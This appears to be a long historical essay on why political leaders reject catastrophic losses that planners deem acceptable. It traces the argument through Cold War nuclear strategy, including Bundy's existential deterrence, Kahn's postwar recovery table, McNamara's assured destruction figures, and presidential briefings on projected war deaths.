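# Why political leaders reject catastrophic losses that technical planners deem acceptable

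## What is the gap between planners and political leaders?

Governments preparing for war or disaster estimate how many people each option could kill in the worst cases. The people who make these estimates are rarely the people who decide. A planner is an analyst, official or engineer who compares options by their calculated losses and does not answer to voters or a ruling party for the result. A political leader is a head of government, minister or legislator who makes the decision and bears responsibility for it. A planner may accept a loss that a leader rejects, even when both read the same estimate. The gap is the difference between the loss a planner would accept based on the calculation and the loss a leader would accept. The argument about this gap began with nuclear weapons and now extends to AI, for which specialists also estimate very large losses.

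In "To Cap the Volcano", an October 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs*, McGeorge Bundy described an "enormous gulf" between what political leaders really think about nuclear weapons and what analysts assume when they calculate who would fare better in a simulated war (recounted in Boyd, 2016, *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*). Bundy had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and had served through the Berlin and Cuban crises. Some analysts could describe tens of millions of deaths as acceptable damage. Bundy wrote that real political leaders, American or Soviet, would see a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one city of their own country as "recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder". Ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond any in history, and a hundred on a hundred cities would be unthinkable.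 The arms-control scholar Feiveson used the same lines in *Thinking About Nuclear Weapons* in 1982, when he argued that the public had handed nuclear policy over to experts.

Bundy was writing during a fight over the next generation of weapons. The United States had been debating an anti-ballistic missile system all year, first as Sentinel and then, after Nixon revised the plan in March 1969, as Safeguard. According to Time's *Kissinger*, a profile from the start of the Nixon administration, the former arms-control official George Rathjens thought the superpowers had a better chance to prevent another round of the arms race than they would soon have again. The administration believed it could wait some months. Bundy's claim helped the people who did not want to wait. If no leader would trade one city for a military advantage, a lead in warheads was worth little, and a country would lose little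 by giving it up in a deal. In 1972, as the historian Cameron describes, the two governments agreed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive arms.

### Expected loss

A planner who compares dangerous options usually starts from expected loss, multiplying the probability of each outcome by its loss and adding up the results.

Suppose a government must live with one of two hazards. A steady hazard kills 1,000 people every year. A rare hazard has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, since 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000.

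A planner who ranks options by expected loss alone has no reason to prefer one hazard to the other, which makes some sense. If a thousand countries each faced the rare hazard independently for a century, they should expect about ten catastrophes and 100 million deaths in total. The steady hazard would also kill 100 million people in those countries over the century.

But a leader governs one country for a few years. Over a decade in office, the steady hazard kills 10,000 people for certain. The rare hazard gives the leader a 99.9 per cent chance of no deaths and roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 10 million people. That averages to about 10,000 deaths, but no leader would experience the average. A leader might choose either hazard. One who cared only about getting to the end of the term might well choose the rare hazard, since it will almost certainly cause no deaths in that time. One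 who thinks of 10 million deaths as the end of the country would choose the steady hazard. This preference for many small losses over one large loss with the same expected toll is called catastrophe aversion.

The gap can be measured in expected deaths a year by lowering the yearly probability of the rare hazard until the leader who dreads it is willing to accept it in place of the steady one. If that happens only at 1 in 100,000, the leader is accepting an expected loss of 100 deaths a year. The planner would have accepted 1,000, so the gap is 900 expected deaths a year.

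### Four claims in one passage

Bundy gave no probabilities and did no arithmetic of this kind, and readers can easily read more into his passage than he put there. It can support claims about how bad a single catastrophe is, whether a low probability makes it tolerable, whether it has to follow from the leader's own decision, and whose people die.

Bundy asserts that, for political leaders, losing even one city is too much, which makes calculations of relative advantage irrelevant to their decisions. Suppose one model of a war has the United States losing 40 million people and the Soviet Union 80 million, and a second model reverses the figures. An analyst can call the difference an advantage, but both wars are so far beyond what a leader with a one-city limit would accept that the difference cannot help with the decision. Bundy still held this view in 1978, when The Harvard Crimson reported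 on a speech he gave at Harvard. He called the think-tank analysts who set acceptable levels of death "inhuman" and pointed to Hiroshima as evidence of what losing even one city would mean. By then he was judging the analysts as well as describing how leaders think.

The 1969 sentence covers a decision that *would bring* the bomb but doesn't address one that only might. Bundy knew the difference from experience. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, records that Bundy put the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at one in 100, while Douglas Dillon, another of Kennedy's advisers, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Even on the very optimistic assumption that war would have cost one American city and 500,000 lives, Bundy's figure gives an expected loss of 5,000 deaths. Yet he defended Kennedy's handling of the crisis for decades. In the 1978 speech he said that there had been a nuclear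 danger but no readiness to take the nuclear step. Schwartz and Derber (1989), in *The Nuclear Seduction*, are more critical, writing that leaders on both sides seem to have understood that a nuclear war would probably devastate both societies whatever the balance of weapons, and were occasionally willing to risk it.

Boyd takes the claim much further than Bundy did. He discusses a calculation by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found a chance well above 95 per cent that an American first strike would destroy all 20 of China's silo-based long-range missiles. That leaves a chance of up to 5 per cent that a missile survives. If a surviving missile killed 500,000 people in one city, the expected loss from the strike would be as high as 25,000 deaths. The figure of 500,000 is the top of an estimate that Boyd cites for a 10-kiloton bomb in New York, a far smaller weapon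 than those missiles carry. Boyd thinks American leaders would refuse the gamble, and he argues that an enemy with no missiles left could still build a crude bomb from spare plutonium and deliver it months later by boat. He may be right, but his claim about leaders concerns risk tolerance, the greatest probability of a stated harm that a decision-maker will accept, and it needs its own evidence.

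Bundy ties the loss to the leader's own decision, since a blunder is somebody's fault. Boyd's material suggests that leaders dread losing a city even when no decision of theirs would cause it. He counts radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union and some 1,400 more at American ports, all there to stop a terrorist bomb. The 1969 passage leaves out leaders who decide nothing and let a danger grow, though many disasters happen that way.

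Bundy is writing specifically about the loss of one of a leader's own cities. He knew that leaders could treat other people's cities differently. According to a 1989 review in The New York Review of Books, Bundy found in his history of nuclear decisions, *Danger and Survival* (1988), that Truman had no qualms about bombing Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Allied cities fall somewhere in between. Boyd quotes two opponents of missile defence, Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, who argue that overthrowing a rogue leader would not justify even a small probability of losing an American or allied city.

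Read strictly, Bundy's claim is only that a leader will not knowingly make a decision that costs the country one of its cities, which leaves open whether a leader would accept some risk of that loss.

### Existential deterrence

In the 1980s Bundy turned the observation into a theory of why nuclear peace had held, which he called existential deterrence. He set it out in "The Bishops and the Bomb", a June 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books on the American Catholic bishops' letter about nuclear war. Bundy argued that each superpower had many thermonuclear weapons, that some would survive even the strongest surprise attack, and that nobody could know in advance what the attacked country would do with them. The possible loss was far greater than anything an attacker could gain. He concluded that leaders hold back because the weapons exist, regardless of official doctrine or which side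 has more of them.

The theory depends on the claim about severity, because a few surviving weapons can deter only a leader who finds the loss of a few cities unacceptable. Retaliation in this account is uncertain, so the theory also requires leaders to be unwilling to run some *chance* of losing cities. Bundy's 1969 remark about a blunder recognised in advance does not indicate how large a chance is too large.

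The strategist Albert Wohlstetter took the opposing view. In his late-1950s RAND essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he denied that deterrence follows automatically once both sides can deliver nuclear weapons, and he called its requirements stringent. If he was right, planners had to keep calculating how many weapons would survive an attack. Bundy told his Harvard audience that the balance of terror was "very sturdy indeed" and that the country could defend itself with much less than parity. By the same logic, it could have managed with less than assured destruction, the 1960s standard for the damage American forces must be able to do after absorbing a first strike. Bundy described that standard to WGBH as a yardstick for sizing those forces. In *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, he told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 that it was disturbing to think about bombs the way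 people think about battleships.

In *Danger and Survival*, Bundy wrote that a leader decides by weighing the consequences for "his own country, his own power, and his place in history," not the harm he can do to the enemy. The last two concerns are personal, and a planner's calculation doesn't include them.

He allowed exceptions. As the review of the book notes, he accepted that a state might run the nuclear risk in despair when facing defeat in a conventional war, or if it saw a good chance of disarming the enemy completely. He also granted that American superiority may have stiffened Kennedy's resolve over Cuba, so he gave the balance of forces some weight. In a 1989 review of Steven Kull's interviews with defence policymakers for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the merits of missile defence did depend on technical analysis, but he complained that a number of the analysts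 had found the new weapons programmes too attractive to bother giving a rational argument for them.

### What would count as evidence

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is consistent with Bundy's claim but also with many others, such as the possibility that neither superpower ever wanted to attack. Showing that deterrence worked requires explaining why something did not happen. The lecture notes in NuclearPolicy101's *Deterrence* (2025) compare this to dividing by zero, because nearly any answer can result.

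Public statements are not much better evidence. According to Feiveson's essay, presidents and politburos may not believe the strategists' refined calculations but do not think it prudent to say so. A leader who privately thinks the calculations are absurd may still fund the weapons they are used to justify.

Private records are more useful, especially those that show how a leader responded when planners presented a favourable calculation. Bundy's claim gains support if leaders rejected an attack because a few enemy weapons might survive it. Evidence that leaders knowingly accepted the loss of one of their own cities to achieve some goal, or that their decisions depended on whether they would lose one city or ten, would weaken the claim. A leader who ran a small risk of war does not refute the 1969 sentence, but enough such cases would suggest that existential deterrence is weaker than Bundy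 thought. Researchers can test the more general idea of catastrophe aversion by presenting politicians and analysts with two hazards that have the same expected loss and seeing whether the politicians are more likely to avoid the rarer but larger one.

Boyd sets out the historical case against Bundy, which comes mainly from Lieber and Press and from the policy analyst Ward Wilson. Lieber and Press point to the two world wars and argue that every war begins with at least one country taking a tremendous risk, often a bigger one than losing a city. Wilson goes further and says that the destruction of cities has seldom moved leaders at all. His main example is Japan in 1945. Conventional bombing had already wrecked its cities, but he says it surrendered because the Soviet Union entered the war. Boyd replies that the critics' case is thin because they must go back seven decades for their examples.

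That reply is inadequate because the absence of nuclear war for seven decades also means there has been no direct test. A better answer is that the examples differ somewhat from the cases Bundy described. The governments of 1914 gambled, and few of them foresaw the losses, whereas Bundy's leader does foresee them. Japan's rulers were deciding whether to stop a war after the cities had burned. Still, Wilson's example counts against the idea that losing a city outweighs everything else for every government.

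Boyd's evidence is indirect. He uses the economic concept of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they buy, and concludes from spending against nuclear terrorism that American leaders cannot tolerate even one detonation. But the same government also bought accurate missiles and stealth bombers suited to a first strike, and those purchases suggest the opposite. Boyd considers whether leaders tolerate more risk when a vital interest is at stake, but finds this hard to believe. It seems to me that one could only settle this question case by case.

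Bundy's claim about Soviet leaders needs separate evidence, because he had worked closely with two American presidents but had no similar experience with Soviet leaders. Outside analysts had to guess what losses the Kremlin would accept. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) described analysts who drew different conclusions from the Soviet Union's loss of 25 to 30 million people in the Second World War. Some concluded that Moscow would accept proportionately heavy losses again if it could eliminate the United States as a major power, while others disagreed.

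## How did nuclear planners decide how many deaths were acceptable?

American planners in the 1950s and 1960s estimated how many people the United States could lose and still recover, and how many the Soviet Union would have to expect to lose before its leaders ruled out an attack. Both figures ran to tens of millions, and readers often confuse them.

### Kahn's postwar states

Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose main client was the Air Force. He made the best-known attempt at the first estimate in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which sold 30,000 copies. Many people then believed that a nuclear war would wipe out humanity. Kahn answered that "disasters come in very different sizes" (quoted in the Hoover Institution's summary of the book).

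His method was to treat a war as having many possible outcomes, estimate the dead in each, and ask how long the country would take to rebuild. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), a RAND paper, he also weighed genetic damage and the medical problems that would follow a war. The book has a table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States":

| American dead | Years for the economy to recover |
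|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so the last row describes the deaths of almost nine in ten Americans. Kahn wanted governments to see what they would gain by making a war smaller. He attached no probabilities to the rows and did not recommend that anyone accept these losses.

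Suppose a shelter programme would cut American deaths in a nuclear war from 100 million to 20 million. By Kahn's figures, it would also shorten the recovery from more than fifty years to ten. But an official who thinks of either war as the end of everything has no reason to pay for it. Kahn criticised this attitude in an adaptation of his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, on the Hudson Institute's website. He wrote that it led to defeatism and to inadequate preparations, "because they seem useless", and he thought it also pushed governments towards either preventive war or conceding too much.

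The argument holds whatever the probability of war, as long as the shelters don't change it. If the chance of war is *p*, the shelters cut the expected loss from 100*p* million deaths to 20*p* million. But shelters might make American leaders bolder, or convince Soviet leaders that an American attack was coming. If the chance of war rose fivefold, the gain would disappear. Kahn knew about this danger, and in extracts collected in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), he warned against forces that look "trigger-happy" and against making an enemy feel more insecure than necessary.

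Kahn also defended his use of numbers. He wrote that people must quantify even their intuitions to communicate them accurately. He admitted that this could give an appearance of great certainty, and said he had used words like "could" and "about" throughout the book for that reason. He also conceded that nobody could accurately calculate the upper and lower limits of an attack's results, but the table presents its neatly doubling figures without any such caveat.

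Not everyone at RAND could handle such figures calmly. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of RAND's early wargames, the analyst Jim Lipp calculated that using a hydrogen bomb, then still theoretical, in Europe would kill nearly two million people in the best of circumstances. The thought made him "nearly throw up", and he asked to leave the project.

Later work supports Kahn's claim that wars differ greatly in size. *The Postattack Population of the United States* (Lowry, 1966) simulated five attacks under varying assumptions about damage, and deaths in the fifteen outcomes ranged from 2 to 62 per cent of Americans. His estimates of recovery time are harder to defend. Kahn relied on the Soviet example, in which the Germans occupied territory with 40 per cent of the country's people and industry and destroyed a third of its wealth, and the Soviets rebuilt in six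 years. *Economic Recovery* (Hirshleifer, 1965) likewise found nothing in the historical record to justify pessimism about eventual recovery. But the Soviet Union in 1945 still had a working government and a large territory that no enemy had reached. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment doubted that recovery was assured after a large attack. It would depend on whether the survivors could organise themselves, and they would lack some key industrial and technical skills because people in cities were more likely to die.

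Whether a country can recover from a loss is a separate question from whether anyone would choose it. Kahn asked many Americans how many of their own people they would sacrifice to punish Soviet aggression, and after about fifteen minutes' discussion most gave figures between 10 million and 60 million. These figures are the closest his book comes to an acceptable loss, and they are far larger than the single city in Bundy's claim, but none of the people who gave them would have to give the order. Kahn's view of governments was closer to Bundy's. He suspected that most would avoid attacking cities even if they had no military reason to avoid them, since almost nobody wants to be remembered as "the first man to kill 100,000 people".

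### Why ten bombs might not deter

People also disagreed about the other estimate, of what would deter the Soviet Union. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough. In his view, even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, only an insane adventurer would attack. Albert Wohlstetter criticized this argument in his 1958 RAND essay.

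His main objection was that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. He put each bomber's chance of surviving the Soviet attack at around one in a million, even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases in very strong shelters. A few might already be in the air, but they would have to get past defences on full alert.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a force meant to strike back. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered. If a bomber had an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, and the chances were independent, it would clear all five only about a third of the time. Wohlstetter also estimated how many half-megaton weapons it would take to kill half the people in a city of 900,000. Five could be enough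 if the city was unprotected, but strong blast shelters would raise the number to about 60, and deep rock shelters might raise it to more than a thousand.

He also doubted that the damage would be great enough even if the bombs did arrive, because the Soviet Union had recovered "extremely well" from its losses in the Second World War. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) raised the same objection to a popular proposal for a small force able to kill about 10 million Russians, roughly a twentieth of the population. They did not think Moscow would take such a loss lightly. But if Soviet leaders believed that the United States was about to strike first and kill 150 million, attacking and losing 10 million might look like the safer choice. Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that 10 million was "definitely too small" and 150 million more than enough,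 and that nobody could draw an exact line between them. They wanted to threaten many times 10 million deaths and an economic setback lasting at least a generation.

The point about survival stands even if Bundy was right about leaders, because a leader who would never trade one city still has to believe that the city is at risk. The argument from Soviet war losses is much weaker. Hitler's invasion forced those losses on the country, so they show what it could endure, which is a poor guide to what its leaders would choose. Wohlstetter and Rowen are more convincing about a leader who expects to be attacked anyway, since holding back wouldn't save the city.

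### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, turned this argument into the assured destruction standard. In *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (Department of Defense, November 1965), a memorandum for President Johnson, he wrote that the United States must be able to do "an unacceptable degree of damage" to any attacker, regardless of cost.

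The planners began by assuming a well-coordinated Soviet surprise attack on American nuclear forces. They estimated how many American weapons would survive, which for 1970 was more than half, and how many of those would reach Soviet cities. Then they calculated the deaths and industrial damage from the equivalent of 100 one-megaton warheads, 200, 400 and so on up to 1,600. One megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, more than 60 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. McNamara then had to decide how much damage was enough.

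No calculation could settle how much destruction the United States needed to be able to inflict. Two of McNamara's former officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, later described the requirement as a "judgment" that McNamara had reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. The United States had to be able to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book gives the damage estimates behind this judgment: 100 one-megaton equivalents would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry, while 200 would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry.

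In Enthoven and Smith's table, the first hundred warheads would destroy 59 per cent of Soviet industry and kill 15 per cent of the population. The second hundred would destroy only another 13 per cent of industry and kill another 6 per cent of the population. The returns keep shrinking after that, and 400 warheads would kill 30 per cent of the population but destroy only 76 per cent of industry.

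One hundred warheads were enough to meet the industrial half of the standard, but the population half raised the requirement towards 200. By then, each additional warhead added much less destruction. This suggests that the planners chose the percentages partly by looking at where extra weapons stopped being worth the money. They had no evidence that Soviet leaders would risk losing 15 per cent of their people but not 21. McNamara also left a large margin. The 1965 memorandum bases its cost for assured destruction on enough forces to deliver 400 one-megaton equivalents.

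The required percentages fell within a few years. In a December 1964 memorandum to Johnson, McNamara described the aim as "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation," the phrase the National Security Archive used as the title when it posted the document. Two months later he told Congress that killing a quarter to a third of an aggressor's population and destroying about two-thirds of its industry would remove it as a major power for many years. The November 1965 memorandum says that the United States "cannot and need not" state the required damage precisely. By January 1968 McNamara was giving Congress figures of a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

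Some of the drop may have come from a change in how the planners measured Soviet industry. In 1964 they used an index that gave extra weight to war industries, which stood close together and were easy to destroy. In 1965 they switched to total industrial output, and by that measure an attack of any given size would destroy a smaller share of industry. A requirement of one-half on the new measure could therefore mean much the same physical damage as two-thirds on the old one. The switch can't explain the lower population figure, though. The planners had also revised their estimates of deaths, and now expected smaller attacks to kill somewhat more people than they had previously thought.

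These percentages describe losses that the Soviet Union would find unacceptable, not losses that McNamara was prepared to see Americans suffer. The same share of the 1960 US population would have been 36 to 45 million people, and Kahn's table gives the country about twenty years to recover from a loss of that size. This does not contradict the standard, because a country might recover in twenty years from a loss that its leaders would do almost anything to avoid. It is a mistake to treat Kahn's estimate of recovery as a measure of what would deter, and Wohlstetter came close to making it when he cited the Soviet recovery after 1945. The standard does not refute Bundy either, since a force much larger than deterrence requires will still deter.

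### Damage limitation

American deaths came into McNamara's planning under a different heading. Damage limitation meant reducing the harm to the United States if deterrence failed, with shelters, with defences against missiles and bombers, and with attacks on Soviet weapons before they could be launched. The 1965 memorandum compares several programmes against the Soviet forces that the department expected in 1975:

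| Programme | Cost, 1966–75 | American deaths if the Soviet Union strikes first | American deaths if the United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved civil defence | $1.4 billion | 130–135 million | 95–105 million |
| Full fallout shelters | $3.6 billion | 110–115 million | 80–85 million |
| Missile defence of 20 cities, with other measures | $28.1 billion | 80–95 million | 25–40 million |
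| Missile defence of 47 cities, with other measures | $35.7 billion | 50–80 million | 20–30 million |

The Soviet Union could undo much of the benefit by building more missiles. If it did, even a 47-city defence would leave 75 to 100 million Americans dead after a Soviet first strike, and the cost of maintaining assured destruction would rise from $16.8 billion to $28.5 billion. McNamara told Johnson that the Soviets could always keep American deaths above "some tens of millions", for substantially less than the United States would spend on protection. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the following year's budget, he rejected the goal of keeping deaths very low against any Soviet attack as very expensive and probably infeasible.

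In 1965 McNamara recommended extending the approved civil defence programme but not deploying the missile defence. That left the United States open to a Soviet first strike that could kill 130 million people or more. Of the figures in these documents, this one comes closest to a loss that American planners accepted. McNamara did not think it tolerable, but he judged that reducing it would cost too much and might not work.

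McNamara does not seem to have ranked the programmes by expected loss. Full shelters would have cost an extra $2.2 billion and saved about 20 million lives in a war, or roughly $110 per life. If the chance of war over the decade was 1 in 100, the expected cost was $11,000 per life saved, less than two years' income for a typical American family at the time. A planner who cared only about expected deaths would have found that very cheap. McNamara must have thought war much less likely than that, doubted that the shelters would work, or given weight to something besides lives.

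### The fire that planners left out

All these judgements relied on estimates of what a nuclear weapon does. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the historian Lynn Eden found that American war planners had for decades counted blast damage but left out fire damage. On what she calls a very conservative estimate, mass fires would double the damage. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of documents on the question, describes her example of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above the Pentagon. The blast would crush the building and knock down others nearby. Within tens of minutes, a single fire would cover a much larger area, 40 to 65 square miles, and kill everyone in it.

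Planners knew that nuclear weapons start fires. A 1952 RAND study predicted that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion. Eden traces the omission of fire from damage estimates to the habits of the Air Force's target analysts, who had learned to predict blast during the Second World War and kept refining that skill. In one 1953 test, the builders made a house highly fire-resistant to measure the blast better. A Pentagon study suggested that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all of an explosion's effects. An official at the Atomic Energy Commission wrote in 1957 that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

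The issue came up again in 1960, when a joint military staff wrote the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) for general nuclear war. Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that even the destruction at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's damage criteria. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, objected that the staff had ignored both fire and fallout, and he warned of "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Defense Secretary Thomas Gates thought that counting only blast might have inflated the number of weapons required. The staff replied in 1961 that firestorms were unpredictable and "may or may not occur". By 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small had concluded that planners could predict fire about as reliably as blast, but in the early 1990s the admiral who was second in command of the planning staff cancelled further research. He said "Fire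 is gravy", meaning that it added to the damage but did not need to be measured.

The staff's position makes sense for a commander who must be sure of destroying a target and so should rely only on effects that are certain to happen. But the same rule produces dangerously low estimates of deaths and makes an arsenal look weaker than it is. If the assured destruction estimates also left out fire, and fire raised deaths as much as Eden thinks it raised damage, then 100 warheads would have killed nearly 30 per cent of the Soviet population instead of 15 per cent. That would have been well above McNamara's standard, with half the warheads his own figures required.

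The error matters just as much for a country's own losses. A leader who agreed to risk a war on an estimate of 20 million dead might be risking 40 million, and according to Kahn's table, recovery would then take twenty years instead of ten.

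## How did Cold War leaders react to the numbers, and what risks did they still run?

Presidents heard estimates like these in person. From the mid-1950s, a small, secret group called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated each year what a war with the Soviet Union would do to both countries. It briefed the president and the National Security Council, his committee on foreign and military policy. Most of the figures below come from the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). The last row comes from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963), the script of a briefing for Kennedy.

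| Report | War imagined | American dead | Dead on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Soviet bomber attack in 1957 | 3–10 million, in industrial areas | – |
| 1957 | Soviet attack in 1960 | 46–85 million | – |
| 1958 | Surprise Soviet attack in 1961 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet bloc and China |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, with US forces on alert | 60 million | 96 million in the Soviet Union |
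| 1961 | Surprise Soviet attack in 1963 | 48–71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union, 76 million in China |
| 1963 | War in 1964 | 93 million if the Soviets strike first, 63 million if the US does | About 140 million in the Soviet Union |

The real toll of a nuclear war could easily have been worse than the official estimates, which regularly understated the expected deaths and destruction, according to the National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022).

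### Truman and Eisenhower

Harry Truman had formed his view of nuclear weapons before the subcommittee existed. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, his defence officials asked him to move the atomic bombs from civilian to military custody, and he refused. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) quotes the diary of the official who ran the atomic programme, which records Truman saying that the bomb was not a military weapon because "it is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". But Truman also built a stockpile of 720 bombs and approved work on the hydrogen bomb. Before the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, RAND analysts warned officials, including Truman, that using such weapons against cities would be national suicide for both sides.

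Dwight Eisenhower heard the subcommittee's report on 20 November 1958. In the imagined attack, 553 Soviet weapons killed 50 million of the 179 million people in the United States and left another nine million sick or injured. Lethal fallout covered up to half the country. The American retaliation killed 71 million people at once and 196 million within 30 days. The subcommittee still judged that "the balance of strength" would favour the United States.

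Eisenhower's best-known remark from the meeting is that there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. The record of the National Security Council (1958) shows that he was talking about the Soviet Union, though out of context he can seem to be recoiling from 50 million American deaths. He had noticed that the plan targeted every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, and he remembered when the military had been content with far fewer targets. He said that if the first thirty hours went as the briefers described, the attack would already have destroyed the Soviet will to fight, and nobody could go on to demand "100 per cent pulverization". He was arguing that further strikes would bring diminishing returns, much like the argument that later shaped McNamara's standard for assured destruction.

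The record of the briefing contains no comment from Eisenhower on the American dead. He asked for a better list of targets, and he ended the meeting by warmly congratulating the general who had run the study. Minutes leave things out, so this is weak evidence of indifference, but it gives little support to the idea that a president who hears such a death toll will turn against the plans behind it. The State Department's Gerard Smith, who wrote up the same briefing, raised questions about its morality.

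His request led to the first SIOP. The subcommittee's staff compared attacks on military targets, cities and a mixture of the two, and recommended the mixture as the best way to "prevail", meaning that the United States would "survive as a nation" while its enemies lost the will and ability to fight. They added that this outcome would become questionable once the Soviet Union had a long-range missile force. At full force, the plan would have sent more than 3,200 weapons to over a thousand targets. Burr puts the expected deaths in China alone at about 104 million, whether or not China had entered the war.

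The National Security Archive reports secondhand that Eisenhower later said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He approved it anyway in the last weeks of his presidency.

### Kennedy's first briefing

John F. Kennedy heard his first Net Evaluation report on 20 July 1961. Khrushchev was threatening to give East Germany control of the routes into West Berlin, and Kennedy's advisers were arguing about whether to negotiate. Arthur Schlesinger, one of his assistants, had complained that the hard-line case depended on a readiness for nuclear war that nobody had spelled out, and had told Kennedy, "you are entitled to know concretely what nuclear war is likely to mean."

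The subcommittee described an attack that killed 48 to 71 million Americans outright and shattered the federal government. Afterwards, by several accounts, Kennedy turned to his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and said, "And we call ourselves the human race."

The accounts agree on little else. A 1994 article in The American Prospect collects several of them. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, remembered Kennedy walking out in the middle of the briefing and said there was never another, but Kennedy attended the briefings in 1962 and 1963. Rusk, writing in 1990, placed the meeting shortly after the administration took office, while the biographer Richard Reeves placed the remark in September. Bundy also told the story, but he described Kennedy speaking to Rusk as they walked to the Oval Office, so he probably heard it from Rusk. The remark may therefore rest on Rusk's memory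 alone.

Notes written at the time by Howard Burris, Vice President Johnson's military aide, give a less emotional account. Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage that a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. He asked what would happen if the United States attacked in the winter of 1962, and the head of the CIA answered that it would have too few missiles by then for the attack to be as effective. He also asked how long people would have to stay in shelters, and was told about two weeks. Finally, he told everyone present not to reveal even the subject of the meeting.

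The American Prospect took these notes as evidence that the generals had presented a plan for an American surprise attack. The National Security Archive disagrees, because the report that year concerned a Soviet attack and the American reply, and other offices wrote the war plans. The Archive seems right, but Kennedy did ask how well a first strike would work. He may have been testing the generals or simply have wanted to know.

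Five days later he said on television that he would not let the Communists drive the West out of Berlin. He asked for more military spending and called up reserves. By the autumn his staff had written a sequence of steps for a Berlin conflict, which Burr describes. It would begin with small probes along the access routes, then move on to an economic embargo and a conventional attack. If those steps failed, selective nuclear strikes would follow, and then general nuclear war.

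Kennedy had also read a paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Bundy said made a "deep impression" on him. Schelling argued that the purpose of using nuclear weapons in Europe would be to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a general war, which might come "whether we or they intend it or not". A leader who follows this advice accepts some chance of losing a city without ever deciding to lose one, and relies on the other side to fear that chance more than he does.

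### Kaysen's 88 targets

Bundy's own staff seriously tried to design a nuclear war that a president might be willing to start. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Bundy that summer, presented the plan in the White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (5 September 1961).

Kaysen imagined that the Soviets had closed the road to Berlin and beaten back three Western divisions sent to reopen it. Under existing plans, the next step was the SIOP, which would kill 37 per cent of the Soviet population if only the forces on alert took part, and 54 per cent if all forces did. Kaysen asked whether the president would be ready to take that step. The study also ridiculed the military's idea of winning, by which the United States could lose 30 per cent of its people and "somehow or other" be the victor because the enemy had lost 60 per cent.

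The alternative was an attack on 88 points: 46 bomber bases, 26 airfields that the bombers would need on the way to America, and 16 aiming points at missile sites. Forty-one American bombers had to reach their first targets within 15 minutes of one another, and the planners would send 55 to allow for losses. They would cross the border at low altitude and in many places, where Soviet defences were weakest. According to the study, this first raid would probably kill not much more than 500,000 Soviet people. The United States would keep most of its weapons in reserve and tell Khrushchev that his cities would be safe as long as he left American ones alone.

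Nobody could say how many Soviet weapons would survive, and the study allowed for anything from none to almost all of them. Even a few megatons on the largest cities would kill between 5 and 13 million Americans, since "people are easy to kill" in such a war. If there was a one-in-ten chance of that, the expected loss was at least 500,000 American lives, for the sake of access to a city of about two million Germans. A planner could still prefer the raid, and Kaysen did, because he thought the only alternative might be the SIOP. A leader with Bundy's one-city limit would look for a way to avoid both.

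General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, sent the study to the Joint Chiefs of Staff the next day and asked them to evaluate it. Some of Kaysen's colleagues were appalled. The journalist Fred Kaplan reported in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, told Kaysen he was crazy. Kennedy was interested enough to ask his commanders that month whether they could achieve surprise in such an attack. He never ordered one, but Khrushchev dropped his deadline on Berlin in October, so Kennedy never faced the defeat that Kaysen had planned for.

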